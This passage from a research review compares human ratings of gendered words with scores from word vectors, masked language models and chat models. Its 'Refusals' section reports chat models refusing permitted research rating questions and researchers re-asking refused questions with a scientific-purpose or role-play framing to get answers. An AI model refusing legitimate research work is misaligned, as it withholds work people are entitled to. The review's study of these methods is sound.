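One likely reason is that the raters judged associations, while the books show how writers use the words. For example, "weak" is among the negative adjectives most typical of male nouns in the books, although psychologists list it as a feminine stereotype. Writers may mention weakness more often in men because they expect men to be strong. "Effeminate" is an extreme case of the same mismatch.

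The books may also lower the agreement. Hoyle and colleagues combined all the years in the collection, so the scores mix recent descriptions of women and men with much older ones. The noun list also includes emperors, kings, princes, dukes, lords and knights, which probably explains why words such as "feudal" and "Prussian" rank high on the male side even though they are not really stereotypes of men.

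### Occupations and other kinds of people

Gender scores from word vectors have matched human ratings much better for occupations than for adjectives. In the preprint, Garg and colleagues compared scores from Google News vectors with online workers' judgements of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The $r^2$ was 0.66, a correlation of about 0.81. The $r^2$ between the vector scores and the actual proportion of women in each occupation was 0.41, a correlation of about 0.64.

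When they used both to predict the model scores, the stereotype judgements still helped significantly and the workforce figures did not. The vectors therefore seem to contain more than information about who does which job. The result isn't conclusive, because the workforce figures were for 2015 and the news articles came from other years. This mismatch would make the workforce figures look less relevant than they were.

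The choice of vectors also had a large effect. The correlation with women's share of each occupation was about 0.68 for vectors trained on Google News, but only 0.36 for those trained on web pages and 0.29 for those trained on Wikipedia. A good result with one published set of vectors may not hold for another.

Joseph and Morgan examined these choices more systematically. Their survey asked about identities, which are kinds of people such as "judge", "teenager" and "thug", so its results may not carry over to adjectives. Each of 247 American online workers rated four of the 57 identities, and each identity had about 15 raters. The workers rated identities on 17 dimensions: gender, age, goodness, power, activity, five racial or ethnic groups, and links to seven institutions such as family and medicine.

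The gender question measured beliefs about who holds an identity, and those beliefs may just reflect the makeup of the workforce. Raters didn't answer it for "man", "woman" and four similar words, but they did for "mother", "brother" and four other family terms. The family terms may inflate the agreement, as "pregnant" may in a list of adjectives.

Joseph and Morgan then computed scores with twelve sets of vectors, several word lists and seven formulas. They also included three earlier surveys, covering the gender of 287 occupations, the personality of 195 national and occupational groups, and the goodness, power and activity of 654 identities. Across all combinations, the average correlation with the human ratings was 0.32. The average includes combinations that no careful researcher would choose, so it underestimates how well the method can match human ratings.

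The correlations varied most between dimensions, and were higher for links to institutions and gender than for race and age. The choice of vectors could lower a correlation by up to 0.35, but no set of vectors was best overall. Nine of the twelve sets gave the highest correlation for at least one dimension. The choice of formula and word list made little difference, except that using the survey's own gender words lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

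Accuracy varied between dimensions mostly with the spread of the identities' average ratings. The correlation between accuracy and spread (measured as variance) was 0.91, a pattern that range restriction would produce. For example, if the correlation between model scores and human ratings is 0.30 on a dimension where the identities are close together, it would rise to 0.62 if the identities were 2.5 times as spread out and the model's errors stayed the same size.

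The success with gender therefore depends partly on which identities were on the list. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list with strong racial associations and few gendered ones might reverse the positions of race and gender. They give another example with vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove gender bias. The remaining correlation with human gender ratings was 0.05 for identities from that group's data but 0.4 for those in the new survey.

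### Social groups in BERT and RoBERTa

*Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) compared human ratings of social groups with scores from two masked language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Participants placed each group between two opposite adjectives, such as "powerless" and "powerful", whereas gender ratings usually place an adjective between women and men. The study used 16 adjective pairs and 25 groups, including women, men, immigrants and elderly people.

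The survey asked how American society views each group, "while my own opinions may differ", so it asked for knowledge of stereotypes. Some participants commented that they felt unqualified to speak for others. Of the 247 people who took part (coincidentally the same number as in Joseph and Morgan's survey), only 133 passed the quality checks. The checks required participants to name the group they had just rated, recall traits they had marked high and low, and give similar answers when a group appeared twice. Each group ended up with 20 sets of ratings.

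#### The sensitivity test

To score the models, Cao and colleagues introduced the sensitivity test (SeT), which measures how much a model would have to change before a given trait became its top prediction. They reasoned that a model may give the same low probability to "competent" after "Blind people are" and to "kind" after "Men are", but have been trained on far fewer sentences about blind people. It might then take less new text to change its prediction about blind people than its prediction about men.

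The test changes only the last layer of the model, a table of numbers $A$. This layer turns $\vec{h}_g$, the model's internal vector for the blank in a sentence about group $g$, into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The program looks for the smallest change to $A$ that puts the trait word $t$ at least 1 point ahead of every other word:

$$\Delta(g,t)=\min_{A'}\lVert A'-A\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad(A'\vec{h}_g)_t\geq(A'\vec{h}_g)_{t'}+1\ \text{ for all }t'\neq t$$

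It then repeats the calculation with the group hidden and compares the two changes:

$$\mathrm{SeT}(g,t)=-\log\frac{\Delta(g,t)}{\Delta(\text{hidden},t)}$$

The SeT score is positive when naming the group reduces the change needed to put the trait word ahead. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "warm" with a score of 2 and "cold" with a score of 5. To get 1 point ahead, "warm" has to gain 4 points on "cold". The smallest change that does this is the square of the required gain divided by twice the squared length of $\vec{h}_g$. If the squared length is 8 and the group is named, the change is 16/16, or 1. If the required gain is 6 when the group is hidden, and the length is the same, the change is 36/16, or 2.25. The SeT score is then −log(1/2.25), or 0.81. A real vocabulary has thousands of competing words, so the program has to find the smallest change step by step.

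To place a group between "powerless" and "powerful", Cao and colleagues subtracted its score for "powerless" from its score for "powerful".

#### How well the scores matched people

Cao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that people and the model put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They chose the best sentence templates using ratings of four of the groups. The table shows results for all 25 groups and for the 21 not used in this choice. "Masked probability" is Kurita and colleagues' score, adjusted for words that the model splits into pieces.

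| Model score | RoBERTa, 25 groups | RoBERTa, 21 groups | BERT, 25 groups | BERT, 21 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| Masked probability | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.015 | −0.007 |
| Sensitivity test | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.116 | 0.093 |

Cao and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate and the sensitivity test as the best of the scores. Across the 21 groups, however, RoBERTa's agreement of 0.174 is only weak on the scale the paper cites, which counts 0.10 to 0.19 as weak and 0.20 to 0.29 as moderate. It means RoBERTa put about 59% of the pairs in the same order as people did. On these groups, the sensitivity test also loses its advantage over masked probability for RoBERTa, and the embedding score does slightly better for BERT.

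The separate results for men and women are closer to a gender comparison. With the sensitivity test, BERT had a $\tau$ of 0.383 for men and 0.067 for women, and RoBERTa had 0.200 for men and 0.083 for women. With 16 traits per group, chance alone would produce a value beyond ±0.36 about one time in twenty, so only BERT's result for men is distinguishable from zero, and by a small margin.

The human ratings suggest why men might be easier for the models. Among White participants, who made up 55% of the sample, the average ratings of men ranged from 40 to 85 on a 0–100 scale, with a standard deviation of 16. Those of women ranged from 34 to 66, with a standard deviation of 8. Men scored high on power, status and dominance, while most ratings of women were fairly close to the middle. Because the ratings of men were more spread out, a model with equally large errors for both would reproduce the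 order of the traits better for men.

### Personality traits in seven masked models

Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested seven masked models, namely a base and a large version each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the smaller DistilBERT. They combined trait words with 94 pairs of gender words in six templates, and calculated how much each trait raised or lowered the probability of each gender word. They then analysed these association scores with a mixed model, a statistical method that separates the effect of interest from variation between the materials:

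$$\text{association}=\beta_0+\beta\times\text{gender}+u_{\text{template}}+v_{\text{trait word}}+\text{error}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average difference in score between male and female gender words, and a positive value means a male lean. The terms $u$ and $v$ give each template and each trait word its own baseline score. If one template raises the scores for both women and men, the template's term captures that increase instead of $\beta$.

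The formula still assumes that the gender difference is the same in every template, but it clearly wasn't. For traits related to agreeableness, BERT-large had a difference of 1.74 in templates without the word "personality" and 0.01 in templates with it. A statistical model that let the gender difference vary between templates would give less certain results, especially with only six templates.

This comparison also differs from the others because nobody rated the adjectives by gender. Shrestha and colleagues used psychological studies in which women and men described their own personalities. In those studies, women score higher on agreeableness and lower on emotional stability, with little or no difference in extroversion, conscientiousness and openness. A language model could match people's stereotypes well even if it matched these self-descriptions poorly.

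Shrestha and colleagues found partial agreement with the psychological studies: RoBERTa-large linked agreeableness with women, and BERT-large linked emotional stability with men. But BERT-large linked all five personality dimensions with men and RoBERTa-large linked all five with women, so each would match some human differences regardless of what it had learned about particular traits. Subtracting each model's average over the five dimensions removes this overall tendency.

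| Dimension | BERT-large | After subtracting its average | RoBERTa-large | After subtracting its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 1.01 | 0.35 | −0.26 | 0.39 |
| Extroversion | 0.71 | 0.05 | −0.86 | −0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.02 | −0.77 | −0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.05 | −0.77 | −0.12 |
| Openness | 0.35 | −0.31 | −0.61 | 0.04 |

After the subtraction, emotional stability is the most male dimension in both models, which fits the human studies better than the original scores suggest. Agreeableness is only slightly female in both, so it fits the human studies less well than it first appeared to.

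A further test supports this reading. The main analysis used only positive words, so Shrestha and colleagues added their opposites to the RoBERTa-large analysis and reversed the sign of those scores. The female lean on agreeableness fell from −0.70 to −0.01, which can happen only if words for disagreeable traits also lean female. RoBERTa-large was linking trait words in general with women, not just agreeable ones.

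### Strong associations and weak ones

The studies report different measures of agreement, so the table shows each result as the share of word pairs that people and the model put in the same order. Guessing would give 50%. The conversions are approximate, except for Kendall's $\tau$, which converts directly.

| Comparison | Reported agreement | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 230 adjectives | *r* of about 0.31 | 60% |
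| Hoyle and colleagues, 300 adjectives | *ρ* = 0.33 | 61% |
| Joseph and Morgan, average of all combinations | *r* = 0.32 | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues, RoBERTa, 21 groups | *τ* = 0.174 | 59% |
| Garg and colleagues, occupations | *r* of about 0.81 | 80% |

The four results near 60% come from very different words, people and models, so their closeness is probably a coincidence. But they show that an overall correlation of about 0.3 leaves about four pairs in ten in the wrong order. How likely a particular pair is to be in the right order depends on how strong the words' gender associations are.

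Joseph and Morgan tested this by comparing each identity on each dimension with all the others that the survey clearly placed above or below it. With the best set of vectors, word list and formula for each dimension, the model ordered 74.9% of these pairs correctly. For the gender of occupations, the figure was 82.1%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best combination after seeing the results and left out pairs that the survey did not clearly separate.

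Errors were concentrated near the middle of each scale. Identities with extreme ratings were almost always in the right order relative to the others, while results for those near the median varied widely. Of the factors tested, which included a word's frequency and number of senses, only distance from the median consistently predicted accuracy in all four sets of survey data.

This pattern would appear even if the model were equally accurate across the whole scale. A small error can move a word near the middle past many close neighbours, but it rarely changes the order of words at the ends. If ratings and scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, a word with an average rating is ordered correctly against a random other word 69% of the time. For a word rated two standard deviations from the average, the figure is 88%. More ordering errors near neutral therefore don't show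 that a model has learned less about neutral words.

Joseph and Morgan also conclude that vectors are most accurate for beliefs that people share. Agreement is hard to separate from extreme ratings, because an average can be close to the end of a scale only if nearly everyone answers close to that end. An average near the middle may combine two opposite views, and a model that had learned either one would appear wrong. Testing whether agreement itself matters would require comparing words with similar averages but different amounts of disagreement.

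Joseph and Morgan suggest that researchers who use vectors without a survey may be safest studying only the most extreme model scores. Their evidence supports this only indirectly, because they selected beliefs that were extreme in the survey rather than in the model. A model score can be extreme for reasons unrelated to what people think, as the scores for "honorable" and "masculine" were in the vectors trained on historical text.

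For each group, Cao and colleagues took the three traits with the highest model scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether people placed the group on the same side of the midpoint. With the sensitivity test, RoBERTa's scores agreed with the human ratings for 65% of these traits. For women, they agreed on all three of the highest traits and none of the three lowest. White participants had rated women above the midpoint on 13 of the 16 scales, so picking traits at random would probably also have produced agreement on most of the highest traits and disagreement on most of the lowest.

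Strong human associations don't guarantee agreement either. In Jiao and Luo's study, the model scores hardly followed the ratings of male-rated Chinese adjectives, although some of those adjectives were rated above 4 out of 5. To find out where a model does worse, a researcher can convert its scores to the human scale with a fitted line and plot the size of each word's error against its rating. Larger errors in one part of the scale would mean that the score works less well there, while errors of equal size throughout would mean that neutral words are only harder to rank.

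## Chat models that rate words themselves

A chat model can answer the same questionnaire as people, on the same scale, but it may give a near-neutral rating because it was trained to be cautious. Its training data may also include the published ratings that researchers compare its answers with. The studies discussed here, all from 2025 and 2026, used words of every type, nouns for people, or descriptions of bodies. None used a list of only trait adjectives.

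### Gender on the Glasgow scales

In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde and colleagues gave eight models from 2024 the questions behind seven of the Glasgow scales. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and six were small open models. The models generally agreed with people more on how exciting, pleasant, concrete, familiar or easy to picture a word is than on its gender or dominance (how much in control it makes people feel). The two OpenAI models did best overall, but Google's small Gemma 2 also did well on gender.

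A model's ratings may correlate less well with people's on a scale simply because people disagree more about it. To allow for this, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, correlated the ratings of every two people who had rated the same list of words, and then each model's ratings with each person's. They tested four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0. The table gives the gap between the two sets of correlations as *d*, which is positive when people agreed with each other better than the model agreed with them.

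| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Dominance | −0.53 | −0.59 | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| Gender | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

On dominance, three of the four models matched people better than people matched each other, so disagreement among the raters probably explains much of the low correlation. It does not explain the results for gender, where GPT-4 matched individual raters about as well as they matched each other and the other three models did worse. On the other six scales, GPT-4 matched raters better than they matched each other. A model that had learned the average view of gender would do the same on that scale, because its ratings would not include a second person's quirks.

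Conde and colleagues kept the original wording of the question, while Xu and colleagues asked how "human beings" would rate the words. They made this change because the models had responded to questions about the senses with objections that they have no body. With the new wording, a rating on the gender scale is the model's report of what people think, which is closer to stereotype knowledge.

### Disagreement between models

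Chat models also disagree with each other about gender more than about most other properties of words. *Machine individuality* asked ten open-weight models, most of them from 2025, to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, including the Glasgow gender scale. Each model rated each word five times with some randomness in its replies. The study then split each rating into parts:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

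Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\tau_i$ is how far from it the models collectively rate word $i$. Model $j$'s general tendency to rate towards one end of the scale is $\beta_j$, its own leaning on word $i$ is $\iota_{ij}$, and the random variation between its replies is $\varepsilon_{ijk}$.

Suppose one model rates "gentle", "witty" and "stubborn" as 2, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). If a second model answers 3, 5 and 6, it rates every word one point more masculine, which does not affect a correlation. If the second model instead answers 2, 5 and 4, its average is the same as the first model's, but the two differ on "witty" and "stubborn".

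Individual models' leanings on particular words accounted for 34.0% of the variation in the gender ratings, the largest share on any of the 14 scales, compared with 4.8% for pleasantness. That leaves at most 66% for the part that all models share. If the word-specific leanings are independent of the shared part, the gender ratings of two of these models would typically correlate at no more than about 0.66, even after averaging away the random variation. A result from one chat model may therefore not hold for another.

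Two features of the study may make the disagreement look larger than it would be for adjectives. Most of the 107,083 words probably have little to do with gender, and when ratings vary little from word to word, even small differences between models make up a large share of the variation. The formula also counts differences in how much of the scale the models use as disagreement about particular words. If one model rates three words 2, 4 and 6 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, their ratings correlate perfectly, but the formula still counts the differences on the first and last words as disagreement about those words.

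### Thirty-three answers from one model

Running a model many times does not reproduce the variety of answers that a group of people gives. Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025) tested this in *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics* with 116 German noun phrases that refer to people, such as the words for "movie star" and "ancestor". For each phrase, 33 people chose male, female or neither, and those who chose male or female rated the strength of the association from 1 to 5. Three models from 2024 answered the same questions 33 times per phrase at temperature zero.

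The table shows how many phrases received each label from the largest number of answers.

| | Male | Neither | Female | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 65 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 69 | 16 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 36 | 67 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 111 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two larger models came close to the human totals, while the smallest labelled nearly everything male. But the answers to single phrases were very different from people's. Lang and colleagues measured agreement on a phrase as the share of all pairs of answers that match:

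$$P_i=\sum_{j}\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of answers with label $j$, and $n$ is 33. For *Scheusal* ("beast"), 14 people chose male, 14 neither and 5 female, which gives (182 + 182 + 20)/1056, or 0.36. People agreed perfectly on only two of the 116 phrases, the words for "gangster" and "living being". Each model always gave the same label for most of them. When a model's answers varied, they were nearly always split between "neither" and one gender, whereas people often used all three labels for the same phrase.

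A model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer each time, so asking it 33 times is little different from asking once. Its answers may give a reasonable estimate of the most common human label, but they cannot be used to measure how much people disagree, which matters for words like "effeminate".

### Gender in descriptions of bodies

The most detailed recent comparison covers physical descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", rather than traits. Wan and colleagues collected 316 descriptions in a dataset called GAPA (Gender Associations of Physical Attributes). Of these, 170 came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, 50 from participants who looked at pictures of people, and 96 from six popular novels. The dataset has 14,706 ratings from 304 people in the United States.

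Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely someone is to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has the attribute. No participant rated the same description for more than one gender, which discouraged direct comparisons. Because participants judged what someone would say, the ratings measure shared associations more than the participants' own beliefs.

For 53% of the descriptions, one gender's average rating was significantly higher than the others. The share with some gender lean is probably higher, because each average came from only about 16 ratings, and two averages had to differ by roughly a point to be significantly different. Across all descriptions, the averages were 4.50 for women, 4.29 for men and 3.98 for non-binary people. Women's lead over men came entirely from the descriptions supplied by chat models (4.71 against 4.25). In the other two groups of descriptions, the average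 for men was slightly higher. A researcher who lets a chat model choose the words may therefore get a list that leans towards one gender.

The ratings for women and men were far from exact opposites, with a correlation of only −0.16 overall. The correlation was −0.61 for descriptions written by participants and +0.27 for those from novels. The participants had been asked which features made a person look like a woman, a man or a non-binary person, so they listed features that separate the genders. Novels also contain unusual descriptions that few people would apply to anyone, which get low ratings for both women and men.

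The ratings therefore reflect both gender and how common a description is. A model can match them well by learning only which descriptions are common, as this invented example shows.

| Description | People, woman | People, man | Model, woman | Model, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown eyes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| a warm smile | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| a crooked nose | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
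| webbed fingers | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.99 for women and 0.97 for men. But a description's gender lean is the difference between its two ratings, and the correlation between the model's differences and people's is zero. People link the smile with women and the nose with men, while the model gives women and men nearly the same rating on each. Wan and colleagues report a separate correlation for each gender, so their results don't show how well the models match people on the difference.

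### Sixteen models on the same descriptions

Wan and colleagues asked 16 models the same question. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, agreed most closely with people, with an average correlation of 0.669 over the three genders. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed least, at 0.173. The table shows nine of the models, including four open models before and after further training to follow instructions. The last column gives the RMSE (the typical size of the errors), averaged over the three genders.

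| Model | Woman, *r* | Man, *r* | Non-binary, *r* | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, further trained | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B, further trained | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 1.79 |
| OLMo 2 7B, original | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 2.22 |
| OLMo 2 7B, further trained | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 1.46 |
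| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, further trained | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1.03 |

GPT-4o and the original Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, have average correlations of about 0.65, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Wan and colleagues' *p*-values imply that each correlation is based on about 188 of the 316 descriptions, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. These results show little sign that newer and larger models match people's gender associations better, although such models have improved greatly at many other tasks.

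Wan and colleagues compare the models with two human benchmarks: the leave-one-rater-out correlation of a typical rater and the reliability ceiling. On both, people were most consistent about women and least consistent about non-binary people. For these two groups, the models' correlations were usually close to or above a typical rater's.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the models agree least with people about men. In the table, all nine models have a lower correlation for men than for women, but the lowest is for non-binary people. The conclusion holds only after adjusting for the noisier human ratings of non-binary people. That noise is a good reason to adjust, but a reader who sees only the conclusion could easily think it describes the raw correlations.

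### Ratings near the middle of the scale

In GAPA, the models mostly answered between 3 and 5 and rarely chose 6 or 7, while people's answers were spread more evenly over the scale. Lang and colleagues also found that people's strength ratings varied more than the models' ratings. The standard deviation was 1.17 for people, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for the smallest Llama model.

Part of this difference comes from comparing one model with many people, whose individual answers are more spread out than their averages. A fairer test would compare the spread of a model's ratings across words with the spread of the human averages. If the model's ratings were still less spread out, it would be giving weaker associations than people do.

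Ratings near the middle of the scale can also make a model look more accurate, because they avoid large errors. Further training reduced the RMSE of all four open models in the table but did not consistently raise their correlations. More moderate ratings could produce this pattern even if the models were no better at matching descriptions with genders.

By a rough calculation, a program that gave every description the overall human average would have an RMSE of about 0.98. It would do about as well by this measure as GPT-4o or the further-trained Qwen 2.5, without distinguishing masculine descriptions from feminine ones. The calculation uses results from a version of OLMo 2 that Wan and colleagues trained on the human ratings. Its predictions for descriptions outside its training set had a correlation of 0.764 and an RMSE of 0.633. If those predictions were well calibrated, the human averages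 had a standard deviation of about 0.633/√(1 − 0.764²), or 0.98, which is the RMSE the program would have.

### Refusals

Some models in GAPA objected to the question. A typical objection was that non-binary people "can have any eye shape, just like anyone else". Most refusals were to questions about non-binary people, and almost all came from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models that had received further training. The original versions of those open models hardly ever refused, which suggests the further training caused the refusals.

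Some models answered 1 as a form of refusal, but on this scale 1 means that nobody is likely to say such a thing about a non-binary person. If people's average rating is 4, the refusal counts as an error of three points. If researchers discard refusals instead, the remaining ratings may cover only the descriptions that the model did not treat as objectionable. A comparison should therefore report the number of refusals for each gender and give the results both with and without them.

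Researchers can also replace refusals with ratings by asking again. *Machine individuality* repeated refused questions with added text that described a scientific purpose or told the model to play a role. In the end, fewer than 3% of answers were missing on any scale. Repeating questions makes the data more complete, but some ratings then come from a different prompt, and the final figure doesn't show how often the models first refused.

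### Mild associations and trained caution

A neutral answer may reflect trained caution rather than a weak association. The best-known evidence for this comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*. In December 2023, they asked GPT-4 questions about people based on text that did not contain enough information to answer them. On questions about gender, it chose "can't answer" 99.8% of the time. In hypothetical decisions about people, it said yes for 90.3% of women and 89.5% of men.

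They then tested associations indirectly. The model received a list of words and had to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. In the test of career and home words, the score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{career words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}}+\frac{\text{home words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}}-1$$

The score is 0 if the career and home words are divided evenly between Ben and Julia, and 1 if they split completely along stereotypical lines. If 80% of Ben's words are about careers and 80% of Julia's are about home, the score is 0.6. GPT-4 scored 0.76 on this test and 0.68 on a similar one with science words. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, scored 0.95 and 0.59 on the same two tests.

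These results show that a model can answer direct questions neutrally and still have strong gender patterns in its output, but not that it denies knowing the stereotypes. "Can't answer" was the right response to the first set of questions, even for a person who knew every stereotype about women. It is possible to know a stereotype and decline to apply it to an individual, as Devine argued about people.

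The scores are also a poor measure of how strong an association is. The model has to choose a name for every word. If it favours Ben over Julia for "management" by 52 to 48 and always writes the likelier name, its answer is the same as if it favoured Ben by 99 to 1. A high score in the word test and a near-neutral rating could therefore both accurately describe a weak association. The scores depend on the prompt too. The largest Llama 2 model scored 0.04 for careers with one wording, 0.38 with another and 0.65 with a third.

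Comparing a model before and after its further training is a more direct way to look for caution. If the training pulled all ratings evenly towards the middle, their correlations with human ratings would not change, but the correlations would fall if it hid some associations more than others. In GAPA, the correlation for women fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in three of the four open models and rose by 0.18 in Mistral 7B. The falls may be signs of uneven caution, but they are small. The rise may have occurred because a model without further training often follows a questionnaire poorly. Further training could improve its answers for that reason alone, which could hide the effect of caution.

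Wan and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 on human ratings, and the results suggest that a model can contain more information about gender than its answers show. The trained model's correlation with human ratings was 0.764, well above the original model's 0.30 to 0.66. The comparison is not exact, because the two models were tested on different descriptions and the training also taught OLMo 2 something about the ratings. Wan and colleagues then used the trained model to rate descriptions from 100 works of fiction published before 1923. By its ratings, male authors described men with less feminine features than female authors did (4.06 against 4.22). These ratings estimate how present-day Americans would rate the descriptions, which may differ from how the books' first readers saw them.

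*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* examined what chat models produce when nobody mentions gender. It used existing data in which people and three models (Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral) had named the first three words that came to mind for each of more than 10,000 cue words. The study scored the gender of these responses with 12 language models. More concrete cues led to more feminine responses, with average correlations of −0.18 for people and −0.14 to −0.22 for the chat models. (The correlations are negative because higher scores mean more masculine.)

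This result looks like a gender association in the chat models, which had no reason to answer this task cautiously, but it could also arise without one. A concrete cue such as "kitchen" tends to prompt other concrete words, and the models that did the scoring already score concrete words as more feminine. Scoring the responses with human gender ratings would be a better test. The result also doesn't carry over simply to adjectives, which as a group were fairly abstract in this study but did not lean male.

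Researchers could test for caution more directly by asking the same model to rate the same adjectives for both gender and pleasantness. If its pleasantness ratings covered the whole scale but its gender ratings were closer to the middle than people's average ratings, a general habit of giving moderate answers would not explain the difference. Researchers could also ask the model to rate the adjectives by what most people say about women and men, and then by its own judgement. If the first set of ratings were much more spread out, that would show that the model has learned stronger associations than it gives as its own.

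### Published ratings in the training data

The Glasgow norms are freely available online, so a chat model's training data may include them. The model could then match people's ratings by reproducing memorized ones, even if it could not rate words outside the list. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) shows that this is a real possibility for psychological tests. The 21 models it examined could accurately reproduce items from four widely used questionnaires. They could also apply the questionnaires' scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

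The study doesn't show that models have memorised gender ratings, because recalling a few dozen famous questions is much easier than recalling thousands of averages to two decimal places. Results on the Glasgow norms give some reason to doubt that they have. The norms include both gender and pleasantness ratings, so a model that had memorised the whole table should do equally well on both, but models did worse on gender. However, models may have seen the pleasantness ratings more often, because researchers have published many other lists of how pleasant words are.

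In their guide to collecting word ratings with chat models, Conde and colleagues recommend searching the training data for the ratings, which is possible only when the developer has published that data, as with the OLMo models. If the ratings are there, they advise testing the model on new words with new ratings. GAPA, which Wan and colleagues published in 2026, in effect provides such a test for older models, though it covers bodies and not traits. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and could not have learned the GAPA ratings, so recall cannot explain why its own ratings correlated with them at 0.57 to 0.74.

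Having a new group of people rate the same words can also show whether a model is recalling published ratings. Suppose the published averages have a reliability of 0.90. A model that had copied them would correlate with them at 1.00, but with the averages of a new group of the same size at only about 0.90, because it would have copied the first group's random errors too. A model that had learned people's general view perfectly would correlate with both at about 0.95. The two models differ by only 0.05 on each comparison, so the test needs a long list of words. It also needs raters from the same population, since a real change in people's associations would also lower the correlation with the new averages.

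## Which score to believe when the two disagree

Suppose people rate "gentle" as neutral, a model scores it as clearly female, and a researcher has ruled out noise, reversed scales and memorised ratings. The researcher can trust the raters, trust the text the model was trained on, or treat both scores as correct measures of different things. There is a reasonable but imperfect argument for each choice.

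### The argument for human ratings

The simplest argument makes the ratings the standard:

1. Attitudes belong to people. Texts and models have none.
2. People can report what they associate with an adjective, and they do so honestly.
3. The average answer of a suitable group of raters represents the wider population.
4. Therefore, a model score that disagrees with this average is wrong about the population's attitudes.

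A stereotype can exist as a convention even if nobody personally believes it. Imagine a town where everyone privately thinks that women and men are equally emotional, but assumes that the neighbours disagree and jokes accordingly. The stereotype would still appear in the town's newspaper. Researchers would find it if they asked residents what most people think, but not if they asked residents what they themselves believe. The ratings are therefore a good standard only if the raters were asked about the kind of attitude that the researcher wants to measure.

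Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, makes the assumption of honesty more doubtful. *He for she?*, a study of men's support for women's empowerment in northern Tanzania, calls this bias a widely acknowledged problem in such research. For example, people are more likely to endorse gender equality when the interviewer is a woman. The problem is worse if some people misrepresent their views more than others, because comparisons between groups then become unreliable. *Unmasking the anti-gender mindset*, which presents a questionnaire on gender ideology, predicts that the people with the strongest views will hide them most, but does not measure this.

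Researchers can estimate how many people hide a view by asking about it indirectly. In one method, a random half of the participants see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the average counts are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it. *Controlling social desirability bias* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) used a different indirect method with 1,361 German students and found significantly more Islamophobia than a direct question did. Some students had probably hidden their prejudice, though indirect methods can also overestimate prejudice if people misunderstand the instructions.

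None of these studies asked people to rate adjectives, a task that may be less sensitive. The AGSS raters answered mostly online, and someone can report that "decorous" describes almost only women without admitting to any prejudice. Asking people whether they believe a stereotype ("Are women more gullible than men?") is more likely to embarrass them. A researcher could test a few such adjectives with the list method, but not hundreds. Even with 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the estimate for a single adjective would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

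Eareckson and Heilman prefer to ask people directly, because asking about other people's views can reverse the answers. They accept that the wish to appear unbiased may distort some answers.

The raters may also be unrepresentative. Many lists use ratings from students, and an average can hide large differences between groups. This is the easiest objection to address, because researchers can recruit a broader sample or publish separate averages for each group.

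### The argument for text

The opposing argument makes the text the better record:

1. Most writers do not know that anyone will measure the gender associations in their words, so they do not adjust them for a researcher.
2. Their writing reflects associations that are common in their society.
3. A score computed from the text recovers those associations.
4. Therefore, where the score and the ratings disagree, the score is the better record of social attitudes.

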